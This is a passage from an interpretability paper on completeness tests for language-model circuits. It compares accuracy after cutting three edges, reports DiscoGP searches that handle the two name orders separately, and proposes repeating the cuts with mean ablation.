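Cutting all three edges stops the model from doing the task, so the circuit passes the test under the usual interpretation. But cutting any one of them barely affects the full model, while the same cut removes the circuit's only path from the prompt to the output, so the circuit can do no better than chance. The gap between the model and the circuit is about 50 percentage points, and a greedy search would find it at the first step.

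The same figures measure the completeness of the larger circuits. With the three edges cut, the 20 circuits averaged 52.3% and the full model scored 31.2%, a gap of 21 points, compared with less than one point when nothing is cut. The full model scored below chance, so edges outside the circuits seem to favour the wrong name after this removal. Removing whole circuits gave no sign of this, since the complements averaged 45.9%.

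The circuits also leave out routes that work only for some prompts. With the three edges prohibited during the search, DiscoGP could not find a circuit above 80% accuracy for the whole task, but it found sparse and accurate circuits when it handled the two orders of the names separately. A circuit built around the three edges could therefore lack a route specific to one order, and a completeness test should score the two orders separately to find it.

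It is hard to explain why the second cut causes the large drop in accuracy, since the three edges form one path and cutting any of them already breaks it. For instance, once head 10.7 has lost its direct connection to the output, cutting its input from the first MLP can matter only through the few components after the head, but accuracy still falls from 99.8% to 31.6%. Repeating the cuts with mean ablation would show whether this drop, and the 21-point gap that depends on it, is a side effect of setting edges to zero.
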